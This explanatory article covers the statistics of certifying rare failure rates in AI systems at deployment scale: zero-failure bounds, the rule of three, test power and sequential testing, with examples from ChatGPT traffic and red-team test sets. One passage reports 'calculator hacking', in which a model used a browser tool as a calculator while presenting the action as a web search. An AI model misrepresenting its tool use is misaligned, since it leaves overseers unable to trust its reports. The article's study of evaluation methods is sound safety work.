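# Sample sizes needed to certify rare failure rates in AI systems at deployment scale

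## Failure rates, trials and the size of a deployment

Companies that build AI systems test them before release, partly to learn how often a system will do something it should not, such as giving the wrong dose for a medicine or deleting a file without being asked. A few thousand test inputs without a failure provide considerable assurance about a system with few users, but not about one with very many. A model that fails once in every million queries and answers 100 million queries a day fails about 100 times a day, yet a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures.

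Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models (the kind of AI behind chat assistants) process billions a day. The sample size problem is to determine how many test runs, with what results, would justify claiming that a system's failure rate is below a given limit, if testers can only run the system and observe its outputs.

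### Trials, failures and confidence

A trial, or episode, is one run of the system, scored as a failure or not. It can be a single reply, a whole conversation, or a whole task by an agent, an AI system that works through many steps with software tools. The tester decides what counts as a failure, and that decision can change the measured failure rate a lot. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sampled the same prompts many times from several language models and counted as a failure every response that the grader (the person, program or model that scores the outputs) did not label safe and coherent. Under that rule, gibberish and replies labeled "unknown" are failures. A tester who counted only dangerous instructions would get a lower rate from the same outputs.

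The failure rate, p, is the probability that one trial, drawn at random from a stated distribution of inputs, ends in a failure. The output is random as well as the input, because language models usually choose words by sampling, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Broadwater estimates a separate rate for each combination of model, prompt and temperature (the setting that controls how random the word choice is). The rate that matters to a deployment is an average over the deployment distribution, which is the mix of inputs the system receives in real use. If that mix changes, p can change even when the model stays the same.

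Most of the arithmetic assumes that trials are independent and identically distributed. Trials are independent if the result of one carries no information about the result of another, and identically distributed if they are all drawn from the same distribution and so have the same p. Under both assumptions, the number of failures k in n trials follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Broadwater calls independence a modelling abstraction and warns that shared serving conditions can correlate a model's outputs. If they do, the margins of error will be too narrow.

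This kind of testing is called black-box testing because the tester judges the system only by its outputs on sampled inputs, without examining its internals. Broadwater's method, for example, requires only sending prompts to a model over the internet and sorting the answers into categories. Outsiders can therefore use it, but the evidence consists only of n and k.

Suppose a tester wants to certify that p is below some target rate, p0. Because a test is only a sample, a system with a failure rate above p0 may still pass by luck, which is a false certification. To limit this risk, the tester computes an upper confidence bound on p. At a confidence level of 95%, the procedure for computing the bound gives a value below the true rate in at most 5% of repeated tests. After n independent trials with no failures, the 95% bound is about 3/n. The 95% describes the procedure, not the chance that this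 particular system meets the target, which also depends on how plausible a good system was before the test.

### One in a million what?

A failure rate is meaningful only if its unit is stated. If each reply fails with probability p, independently of the others, then a conversation of m replies contains a failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m, which is close to mp when mp is small. One failure per million replies is therefore about one per 100,000 conversations of ten replies each. The difference is larger for agents, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. If each call in a 300-call task had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about one task in 3,300 would contain a failure.

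A single document can give failure rates and sample sizes in different units. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has a new model write it again. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Its example of a failure too rare to find is one that occurs once in ten million conversations, and for coding agents it replayed 120,000 trajectories, each the record of an agent's work on a task. All three units are reasonable, but a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is not 50 times rarer than one that occurs once in 200,000 messages, because a conversation can hold many messages.

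### From a rate to a deployment

The deployment volume N is the number of queries or episodes that the system handles in a stated period, counted in the same unit as p.

The expected number of failures is Np.

If each query fails independently with probability p, all N queries pass with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For small p, this is very nearly 1 − e^(−Np).

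With N = 100 million queries a day:

| Failure rate per query (p) | Expected failures a day (Np) | Chance of at least one in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 100,000 | effectively 100% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | effectively 100% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | effectively 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 | effectively 100% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 63% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 | 9.5% |

Once Np is above about 5, at least one failure is almost certain, and only the count differs meaningfully between systems. Once Np is well below 1, the two columns are nearly equal. The second column also depends heavily on the period. A rate of 10⁻⁹ gives no failures on about nine days out of ten, but an average of 36 or 37 failures a year. At this volume, p would have to be under about 3 × 10⁻¹³, or one in 3.6 trillion, to keep the chance of any failure in a year below 1%.

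The chance of at least one failure depends on whether failures are independent, but the expected number of failures does not, as long as p is the right average. Suppose p = 10⁻⁸, which means one expected failure a day, and failures come only in bursts of 100, each time a new trick for getting past the model's safeguards spreads among users. The average is still one failure a day, but failures now occur on only about 1% of days, compared with 63% in the table.

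Jones and colleagues write the second formula in a more general form, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i produces the unwanted behaviour. They call this the aggregate risk, and note that it can be substantial even when no single query is risky, because low probabilities accumulate over many queries. If the N queries are independent draws from one distribution and each gets one reply, this reduces to the simpler formula, with p as the average of the pᵢ.

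### How large deployments are

The round figure of 100 million queries a day is modest compared with the scale of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant. OpenAI told reporters on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The company had announced one billion in August.

Those figures count people, but N is a number of messages, and OpenAI's message figures are older. The company reported 1 billion queries a day in December 2024 and more than 2.5 billion by mid-2025, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count*. In August 2025 it said the total had passed 3 billion, according to Maginative's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users*. OpenAI does not seem to have published a later daily total. If people in late 2026 send as many messages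 each as they did in August 2025, the total is now around 5 billion a day, but that is a guess. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, which would raise the total. The half a billion people who joined recently may be lighter users, which could lower it.

A rate of one failure per million messages would produce 3,000 failures a day with the 2025 total and 5,000 with the guess. In 2025, 700 million weekly users sent about 3 billion messages a day, which is about 30 messages per user per week, or 1,560 a year. At the same failure rate, there would be about one failure a year for every 640 users.

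An N taken from a press report may combine the traffic of several models. Since August 2026, ChatGPT's free users have had GPT-5.6 Luna by default, while paying subscribers have GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*, so the volume for either model is smaller than the total. Announcements also differ in what they count. When OpenAI compared ChatGPT's search volume with Google's in autumn 2026, it counted each question that triggered a web search, regardless of how many conversations the questions came from, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

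### Failures that add up and failures that must not happen

Whether Np or the chance of at least one failure is the number to watch depends on the harm. Wrong answers add up. More than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health care, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). At 2.5 to 3 billion messages a day that is at least 125 million, so the 100 million queries in the table are less than one assistant's traffic on one subject. Nobody expects zero errors among them, any more than among doctors. What a developer or regulator can sensibly ask is how many there are, how bad they are, and whether people would have done better without the system. If one health reply in 100,000 contained a dangerous error, that would be 1,250 a day. (Per message of any kind, the same rate is one in two million, which sounds a good deal better.)

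Jones and colleagues single out high-stakes risks as those where even one failure can be catastrophic. Serious help with a chemical or biological weapon is such a risk, so the useful number is the chance of at least one failure over the whole time the system is in use. The relevant N may be much smaller than total traffic, because almost nobody asks for such help. Suppose that 1,000 of the day's 100 million queries are real attempts to get it, and that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Averaged over all traffic, the failure rate is 10⁻⁸, and the chance of at least one success that day is the 63% in the table. A tester could correctly describe this system as failing once in a hundred million queries or once in a thousand attempts, but the second rate is far easier to check. It is still not a rate of catastrophe, since a person who obtains instructions may be unable to use them, and a test of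 the model's outputs cannot measure that.

### Bounding, estimating, detecting, comparing

People ask for "the failure rate" when they want different things, and the things call for different tests.

A safety certificate requires bounding p, which means showing that p is below a limit without needing to know its exact value. A system that never fails, tested 1,000 times, gets a 95% upper bound of about 0.3%. At 100 million queries a day, that bound allows about 300,000 failures a day. Reporting this figure as a forecast would be a mistake, since the true number is zero. The bound is that high because 1,000 trials are too few to support a tighter one.

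To estimate p with a margin of error, the tester has to see failures. The uncertainty in a count of k independent failures is roughly √k, so an estimate good to about 10% takes around 100 failures, or 100 million trials at a rate of one in a million. OpenAI checked how well its replay method estimates rates by comparing its forecasts with the rates it later saw in use. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be forecast as 15 or 6.67 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. That is decent accuracy for behaviours common enough to measure, but the method cannot measure rates below 1 in 200,000. At 3 billion messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 15,000 times daily.

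Detection of a new type of failure is harder to quantify, because nobody has told the grader what to look for. Across about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, OpenAI found one new kind of misbehaviour, which it calls calculator hacking, in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. The company says that its automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught this before release. That is a judgement in hindsight about a single case, and the behaviour was the most frequent misalignment in the data set. A rarer failure might not appear in the test. The formula for at least one failure applies to tests as well as deployments, and it gives a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations a 9.5% chance of appearing in a run of a million. If it did appear, somebody would still have to recognise it.

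An evaluator can compare two systems without a trustworthy value of p for either. In OpenAI's own evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 68% fewer responses with factual errors than an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, on complex financial, medical and legal queries, Asianet Newsable reports. That could be a fall from one response in ten to one in 31, or from one in 1,000 to one in about 3,100. Either would be a real improvement, which is all a user choosing between the two models needs to know. A regulator with a limit of one error in 10,000 responses learns very little from the comparison, because the new model would exceed that limit in both cases.

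## What a test with zero failures proves

A system with a 1% failure rate has about a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. Over 299 trials, the chance is just under 5%. The zero-failure bound reverses this calculation, using the number of trials without a failure to find which failure rates could plausibly have produced that result.

### Deriving the bound

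The chance that a system passes n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, just as for N queries in deployment. The higher p is, the smaller this probability, so a clean record is easy to reconcile with a low rate and hard to reconcile with a high one. The tester has to decide how improbable a clean record must be before ruling a rate out, and the usual choice is 5%. The largest rate that survives is the 95% upper confidence bound, and it solves

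(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking the nth root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), and therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 1,000 the answer is 0.2991%.

Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, gets the familiar 3 by taking natural logarithms instead of roots, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 2.996 and p is about 3/n. Both approximations are cautious, because 3 is slightly more than 2.996 and −ln(1 − p) is slightly more than p, so the exact bound is always a little below 3/n.

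After n tests with no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3/n, which differs noticeably from the exact bound only in tiny tests, so an AI system tested thousands of times needs no correction. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule for n above 30. Even at n = 20 it gives 15%, where the exact figure is 14%, but at n = 3 it gives 100%, where the exact figure is 63%. For small tests, Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7) in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, which stays within about 1% of the exact bound from n = 3 upwards.

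### How many clean trials a limit takes

A tester who starts with a target rate p0 and wants to know how long the test must be can solve the same equation for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p0), rounded up to a whole trial.

This is roughly 3/p0. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the result is roughly 4.61/p0.

| Target rate (p0) | Clean trials needed, 95% confidence | Clean trials needed, 99% confidence |
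|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² (1 in 100) | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) | about 30 million | about 46 million |
| 10⁻⁸ (1 in 100 million) | about 300 million | about 461 million |
| 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

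*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models, and gives the same 95% figures for the first four rows. The last row agrees with *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026), which calculates what it would take to certify ordinary software to one failure in a billion runs by sampling alone.

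Cutting the risk of a false certification from 5% to 1% takes 54% more trials, while cutting the target failure rate to a tenth takes ten times as many. Every figure in the table assumes zero failures. A single failure raises the 95% bound from about 3/n to about 4.74/n, so a tester who planned for 299 trials could no longer certify a 1% rate.

### Why the textbook interval fails

Most introductory courses teach a different formula for the 95% interval on a proportion, r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n), where r = k/n is the observed rate of k failures in n trials and the square root is the standard error. If k = 0, then r and the standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from zero to zero, whether n is ten or ten million.

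The normal-approximation formula for a 95% confidence interval is unreliable when a test records no failures. It treats the count of failures as if it followed a bell curve, which works when the tester expects dozens of failures. When the expected number is around one, the distribution is lopsided, with most of its weight near zero. If no failures occur, the formula estimates a spread of zero and gives an interval that contains only zero. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, and each time that happens the interval excludes the true rate. At 100 million queries a day, the interval would put daily failures at exactly zero for a system that produces about 100,000.

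*The use of confidence or fiducial limits illustrated in the case of the binomial* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) introduced the usual replacement, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the largest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would still have at least a stated probability. When k = 0, that probability is (1 − p)^n, so the upper limit is the bound derived above.

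Statisticians call this interval exact because it contains the true rate at least as often as stated, whatever that rate is. According to Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, some regulators insist on exact intervals for this reason, and the Clopper-Pearson interval is by far the most widely used. "Exact" describes only the calculation, not how well the binomial model fits the data. Thulin remarks that statisticians working with binomial data can often be sure the model describes the process accurately. AI testers seldom can, because their trials may be correlated and their test inputs may not resemble real use.

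### Four constants for the same clean result

If a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, different papers can correctly report different upper limits on its failure rate.

| Constant | Type of limit | Upper limit after 520 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | one-sided 95% | 0.57% |
| 3.69 | two-sided 95% | 0.71% |
| 4.61 | one-sided 99% | 0.88% |
| 5.30 | two-sided 99% | 1.01% |

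A one-sided 95% bound allows up to a 5% chance that the upper limit is below the true failure rate. A two-sided 95% interval also has a lower limit and usually splits the 5% evenly, so its upper limit is the same as a one-sided 97.5% bound. After n trials with zero failures, the upper limit is approximately −ln(risk)/n, where risk is the chance of error allowed for that limit. The numerator is −ln(0.05) = 3.00 for the one-sided bound and −ln(0.025) = 3.69 for the two-sided interval, so the two-sided interval needs 23% more trials to reach the same upper limit.

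The one-sided bound is the natural choice for a certificate, which only needs to show that the failure rate is not too high. But the tester has to choose between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval before seeing the data. Reporting a two-sided interval when there are failures and the one-sided 3/n when there are none can reduce coverage below 95% for some true rates, even though a lower limit of zero cannot be wrong. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, made an adjustment of this kind for some years, until its developer removed it for this reason in August 2007.

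When the true failure rate is just above 3/n, a tester who reports a two-sided 95% interval but switches to the one-sided 3/n limit after zero failures will miss the true rate in about 6% of tests. Zero failures occur 5% of the time, and the 3/n limit is then too low. Eight or more failures occur another 1.2% of the time, and the interval's lower limit is then too high. The error is small, but anyone comparing published limits should still check which constant each limit uses.

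### The rule of three in medicine

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 paper gave statisticians the means to handle a count of zero. Its charts showed the confidence limits for a sample and the sample size needed for a desired accuracy. In 1983 James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand gave doctors a rule that needed no charts. If none of n patients had the event, the upper 95% limit on its chance is about 3 in n. Their article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", included the examples of a surgeon with a perfect record, an airline that had never had a fatal accident and a vaccine trial with no major side effects. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also credit a 1981 note by Thomas Louis in *The American Statistician* for the rule.

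That article gives an example, which Winkler and colleagues retell, about the contrast agents used to make organs show up on scans. Suppose the standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a report on a new agent describes 167 patients without one. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%. This is twelve times the old agent's risk, so the report is compatible with the new agent being much worse. Even with the old agent, there is about a 78% chance that none of 167 patients would have a serious reaction. A hospital would need about 2,000 patients without a serious reaction to be 95% confident that the new agent was no more dangerous than the old.

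Drug trials have the same limit. If 1,500 people take a drug in a trial and none has a particular serious reaction, the trial cannot rule out a reaction in one patient in 500. At that rate, a million patients would have 2,000 cases. Even if a reaction does appear in the trial, it may have happened without the drug. INHN's *Potential sampling error in an RCT*, an article from a network for the history of drug treatment in psychiatry, warns that a trial may fail to show that a drug caused an event unless the trial is large enough to have at least an 80% chance of doing so.

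Eypasch and colleagues, from the surgery department of the University of Cologne, collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. In none of the series was a patient reported to have lost a limb or their life because of an injury to a major blood vessel. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 for a series of about 750 operations to 12 in 100 for a series of about 25. Eypasch and colleagues considered it premature or even irresponsible to call keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix based on a single study, as one of the published reports had done.

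In *The American Statistician* in 1997, Borko Jovanovic and Paul Levy derived a slightly different version of the rule, 3/(n + 1), using a Bayesian method that starts from the assumption that every failure rate is equally likely. For the 167 patients, the two versions agree to three decimal places (0.017964 for the original and 0.017857 for the Bayesian version). Only the Bayesian version lets a tester conclude that the rate is probably below the limit.

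### What the 95% refers to

Clopper and Pearson defined their confidence coefficient as the share of repeated samples in which the true value lies between the limits. Because this coefficient describes the procedure and not the particular system being tested, the same test can produce mostly sound certificates or a large share of false ones, depending on which systems are tested.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems to a test that certifies a failure rate below 1% if a system has no failures in 299 trials. If 900 of the systems never fail and 100 fail at just over 1%, about 905 pass, five of them wrongly. If instead 100 never fail and 900 fail at just over 1%, about 145 pass, roughly 45 of them wrongly. The test has the same 95% confidence level in both cases, but the share of false certificates rises from under 1% to nearly a third because more of the submitted systems exceed the limit.

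The 95% upper bound on the failure rate can be too low only for systems whose true rate is above about 3/n. That is the lowest bound n trials can produce, and it requires zero failures. A system that fails at a rate of exactly 3/n has about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of completing n trials without a failure. The chance is 1.1% at one and a half times that rate and 0.25% at double the rate.

A false certification is likely only when the test is too short for the claim it is used to support. Kaur calculated the chance that a model that produces harmful output in one trial out of 1,000 would show no failures on a test. The chance is 73.1% with the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT test set and 59.4% with the 520 of AdvBench. Even with the 2,100 items of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur compared, it is 12.2%. In each case, a developer could truthfully report "no harmful outputs observed". Kaur advises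 also publishing the upper bound on the failure rate, which requires no new measurement. Here it would be 0.57% for AdvBench and 0.14% for the largest set.

A clean record can also be evidence for one candidate failure rate over another. Kaur compares the probability of a clean record under each rate. A record of 520 clean trials is about 14 times as probable if the model fails 0.5% of the time as it is if the model fails 1% of the time, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. If the two candidates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the record is only 1.3 times as probable under the lower one. The lower rate is half the higher one in both comparisons, but in the second, a model with either rate would probably have had a clean record.

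### Starting again after a failure

Ray and Thakkar warn that classical intervals hold only if the tester fixes the number of trials before looking at the data. Stopping as soon as the interval looks good enough makes errors more frequent than the stated rate. This matters less when a test has no failures. To report a bound below the true failure rate p, a tester must run more than about 3/p trials without a failure, and the chance of doing so is 5% no matter how often the tester checks the results.

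A simulation in Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* supports this. An inspector tests products one at a time until the first defect, then computes 3/n, where n is the number of defect-free products before it. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of several defect rates, the range from 0 to 3/n contained the true rate about 95% of the time. When the inspector stopped halfway to the first defect, the range contained the true rate 99.7% to 99.9% of the time, because the defect-free run then had to be twice as long for 3/n to fall below the true rate.

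A tester who responds to a failure by discarding the run and starting another loses this protection. If a system fails 1% of the time, a tester who starts again after every failure will eventually see 299 clean trials in a row, after about 1,900 trials on average. Starting again is justified after a real repair, because the repaired system is a new system. Even so, if a developer makes 20 repairs that leave the true failure rate at the limit and runs a new test after each, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will be clean. Anyone reading the final certificate needs to know how many attempts came before it.

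### Using the bound in further calculations

An upper limit on an error rate can be cautious for one purpose and reckless for another, because overstating a test's false-positive rate can make a sick child look healthy. Winkler and colleagues became interested in clean records when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, had the first positive result in an experimental screening programme for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. They had earlier described the case for doctors in *The First Positive* (2000). With no false positives so far, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/13,000, or 0.023%, for the test's false-positive rate. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000, so if the false-positive rate is at that limit, Casey's chance of having it is below 2%. If the rate is the observed zero, her chance is 100%. Their estimate, which used what experts already knew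 about the test, was 5.3%.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a critique of the rule, objects that combining several upper limits gives a result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies. Suppose an agent's task has ten steps, and a tester runs each step separately 300 times without a failure. Each step has an upper limit of 1%, so adding the limits gives 10% for the whole task. But if the ten failure rates sum to S, the chance of seeing no failures in any of the tests is about e^(−300S), which falls to 5% when S is 1%. The 95% upper limit for the whole task is therefore about 1%, provided that the steps fail as rarely in sequence as they do in isolation.

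## Designing a test that a safe system will pass

To certify a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A system that fails on average once in 20,000 trials meets that target, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. The minimum is about 3/p0 trials, where p0 is the target rate, because with fewer trials even a perfect record cannot rule out a failure rate of p0 at 95% confidence.

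### How often a good system passes

If a test for a target failure rate p0 requires 3/p0 trials without a failure, a system with true failure rate p passes with probability of about e^(−3p/p0). A system exactly at the target has a 5% chance of passing, which is the accepted risk of a false certification. The chance is 22% at half the target and 74% at a tenth of it, so a model that fails once in 100,000 queries would fail a test for 1 in 10,000 about one time in four. For a 90% chance of passing, a system needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than the target.

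The power of a test is the chance that a good system passes it. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate power for tests of dangerous capabilities, which count how often a model succeeds at something it should be unable to do. They observe that evaluators can easily show that a model can do something, but rarely give rigorous evidence that it cannot. They applied their method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent were underpowered for the limits that the accompanying policy claims implied.

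Low power matters most when trials are expensive. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026), each trial is a complete run of fine-tuning, which adapts an existing language model to a new task, and a run fails if the resulting model scores below a set bar. With a limit of one failed run in ten and 90% confidence, the shortest test is 22 runs with no failures. A training recipe that fails 1% of the time passes this test 80% of the time, but one that fails 5% of the time passes only 32% of the time, although its failure rate is half the limit. To give that recipe an 80% chance of passing, the developer has to plan 128 runs and allow some of them to fail.

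When a recipe does not pass the test, Choi and colleagues record the result as "not established" rather than concluding that the recipe is bad. One of their recipes failed in 3 of 59 runs, an observed rate of 5%, but the upper bound on its failure rate was 11.0%, just over the limit.

Raising the standard of evidence can make a test useless if its designers don't check its power, which is the chance that an acceptable model passes. Kaur proposes setting the standard from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as costly as a needless delay, and initially thinks a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% (unsafe) or 0.5% (acceptable). The regulator should then want results that are 100 times as probable at the lower rate, which takes 915 trials without a failure. But a model with the acceptable rate has a 1% chance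 of passing, so the test would reject almost every acceptable model.

### Allowing a few failures

A tester can raise the power by running more trials and accepting a few failures. After k failures in n trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound from the Clopper-Pearson method is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j) = 0.05, summing over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j trials fail. When p is small, the count of failures closely follows the Poisson distribution, which describes rare independent events, and the equation depends only on λ = np:

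e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + … + λ^k/k!) = 0.05.

The bound is λ/n, where λ is 3.00 for no failures, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. A test that allows one failure therefore needs 4.74/p0 trials.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Pass rate at half the target | Pass rate at a tenth of the target | Times better than the target for a 90% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/p0 | 22% | 74% | 28 |
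| 1 | 4.74/p0 | 31% | 92% | 8.9 |
| 2 | 6.30/p0 | 39% | 97% | 5.7 |
| 3 | 7.75/p0 | 46% | 99% | 4.4 |
| 12 | 19.4/p0 | 82% | over 99.9% | 2.2 |

Every plan in the table has the same 5% risk of certifying a system whose failure rate is exactly at the target. Allowing one failure instead of none requires 58% more trials, but it cuts the chance of rejecting a system with a tenth of the target failure rate from 26% to 8%. For a target of 1 in 10,000, that means about 47,400 trials instead of 30,000. If the developer expects the system's failure rate to be only half the target, a test with reasonable power needs more than six times the minimum number of trials.

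It can be reasonable to certify a system that has just failed, because a failure can be weak evidence against the system if the test is long enough. With Kaur's figures, one failure in 520 trials is still about seven times as probable at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, half the ratio for no failures. If the candidate rates are instead 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1.

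*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial counts needed to certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. Its method tests controllers for robots and vehicles that a buyer can run but not inspect. A controller passes with no failures in 45 trials, at most one in 77, ten in 306 or 100 in 2,275. The last of these is an observed failure rate of 4.4%, so a long test can certify a system quite close to the limit.

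### Measuring and comparing rates

Estimating a failure rate takes far more trials than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to 10% needs about 100 failures, which takes about 100/p trials. For a system ten times better than the target, that is 1,000/p0 trials, about 200 times as many as a certificate that allows one failure. An estimate accurate to roughly a factor of two needs only about eight failures, and that precision is often enough to plan staffing for incident reports or to decide whether a problem deserves attention.

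Comparing two models is also expensive, because both rates are uncertain. For failure rates p1 and p2, the usual formula for the number of trials per model is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)².

The 1.645 keeps the chance of declaring an improvement when there is none to at most 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Kaur calculates that telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 if the test must also be able to detect a change for the worse. With 3,679 prompts per model, the tester should expect about 37 failures from the model with the 1% rate and 18 from the other.

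A run of 299 trials with no failures would certify either model below 1%, so the comparison takes about 12 times as many trials for each. Kaur points out that a test set can be too small to compare models but large enough to certify one. As failures become rarer, the number of trials per model approaches 37/p1. A tester would need about 370,000 trials of each model to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 20,000.

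### Checking the results before the end

Frequent checks are harmless in a zero-failure test, but they can raise the risk of a false certification once the plan allows failures. Suppose a tester plans 3.00/p0 trials, then extends the test to 4.74/p0 after one failure, to 6.30/p0 after a second and to 7.75/p0 after a third. Each stage alone has a 5% risk of passing a system whose failure rate is exactly p0, but the chance that such a system passes at one of the four stages is about 11%. If the tester keeps extending the test indefinitely, the system will eventually pass.

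To save trials, GS and colleagues suggest adding more only while certification still looks feasible, but they do not adjust the bound for these repeated checks. A tester who used the first four sizes in their table (45, 77, 105 and 132 trials) this way would have about a 20% chance of certifying a controller that fails exactly 5% of the time, twice the intended risk.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the tester check the results after every trial. The tester chooses two failure rates in advance, the target p0 and a better rate p1, such as p0/10. After each trial, the tester calculates how many times more probable the results so far are at p1 than at p0. This ratio starts at 1. A clean trial multiplies it by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), which is slightly more than 1, and a failure multiplies it by p1/p0, which is a tenth in this example. The tester certifies the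 system if the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it if the ratio falls to a tenth or lower.

The rule keeps the risk of a false certification at or below 5% however often the tester checks the results. If the true failure rate is p0, the ratio's expected value after the next trial equals its present value, like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. Such a gambler, starting with $1, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the true failure rate is higher than p0, the bets are unfavourable and the chance is lower still.

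If p1 is a tenth of p0, a system passes the sequential test after 3.33/p0 trials without a failure, and each failure adds about 2.56/p0 trials to that requirement. The test rejects a system that fails twice within the first 2.56/p0 trials. A system that fails at a tenth of the target rate passes about 96% of the time and takes about 4.1/p0 trials on average. That is about a third fewer than the 6.30/p0 trials in the fixed plan with similar power, which allows two failures. A system that fails at half the target rate passes only about a third of the time, little better than under the one-failure plan.

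Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar saving for their sequential test, up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. Sequential testing saves trials compared with fixed plans that allow failures because it stops early when the results are clear. The saving does not apply to the 3/p0 clean trials of a zero-failure test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls a test procedure valid if the chance that it ever certifies an unsafe system stays below a stated level, even if the tester chooses when to stop as the results arrive. The paper proves a lower limit on the number of clean trials any valid procedure needs. For a single-step task, this limit equals the zero-failure figure of ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p0).

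Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that testing each step of a multi-step task from a prepared starting point can take far fewer trials than testing the whole task. In their example, an agent has to pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task, and the evaluators want to show, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of doing so within a given number of attempts (each a try at one milestone) is at most 1%. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, ten clean trials at each milestone, 40 in all, are enough for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they are enough for only ten. Testing the whole sequence of attempts directly would take about 370 clean runs in either case. The saving depends on the assumption that an agent in real use is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was in the test, whatever it has already tried, and the test does not check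 this.

### Bounds that hold at any time

Wald's test gives a verdict on one target. A confidence sequence gives a bound after every trial, with at most a 5% chance that any of these bounds, however long the test continues, is below the true failure rate. Statisticians call such methods anytime-valid. One can be built from Wald's ratio. The tester fixes p1 in advance, and after k failures in n trials the upper bound is the largest p that solves

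n(p − p1) − k × ln(p/p1) = 3.00.

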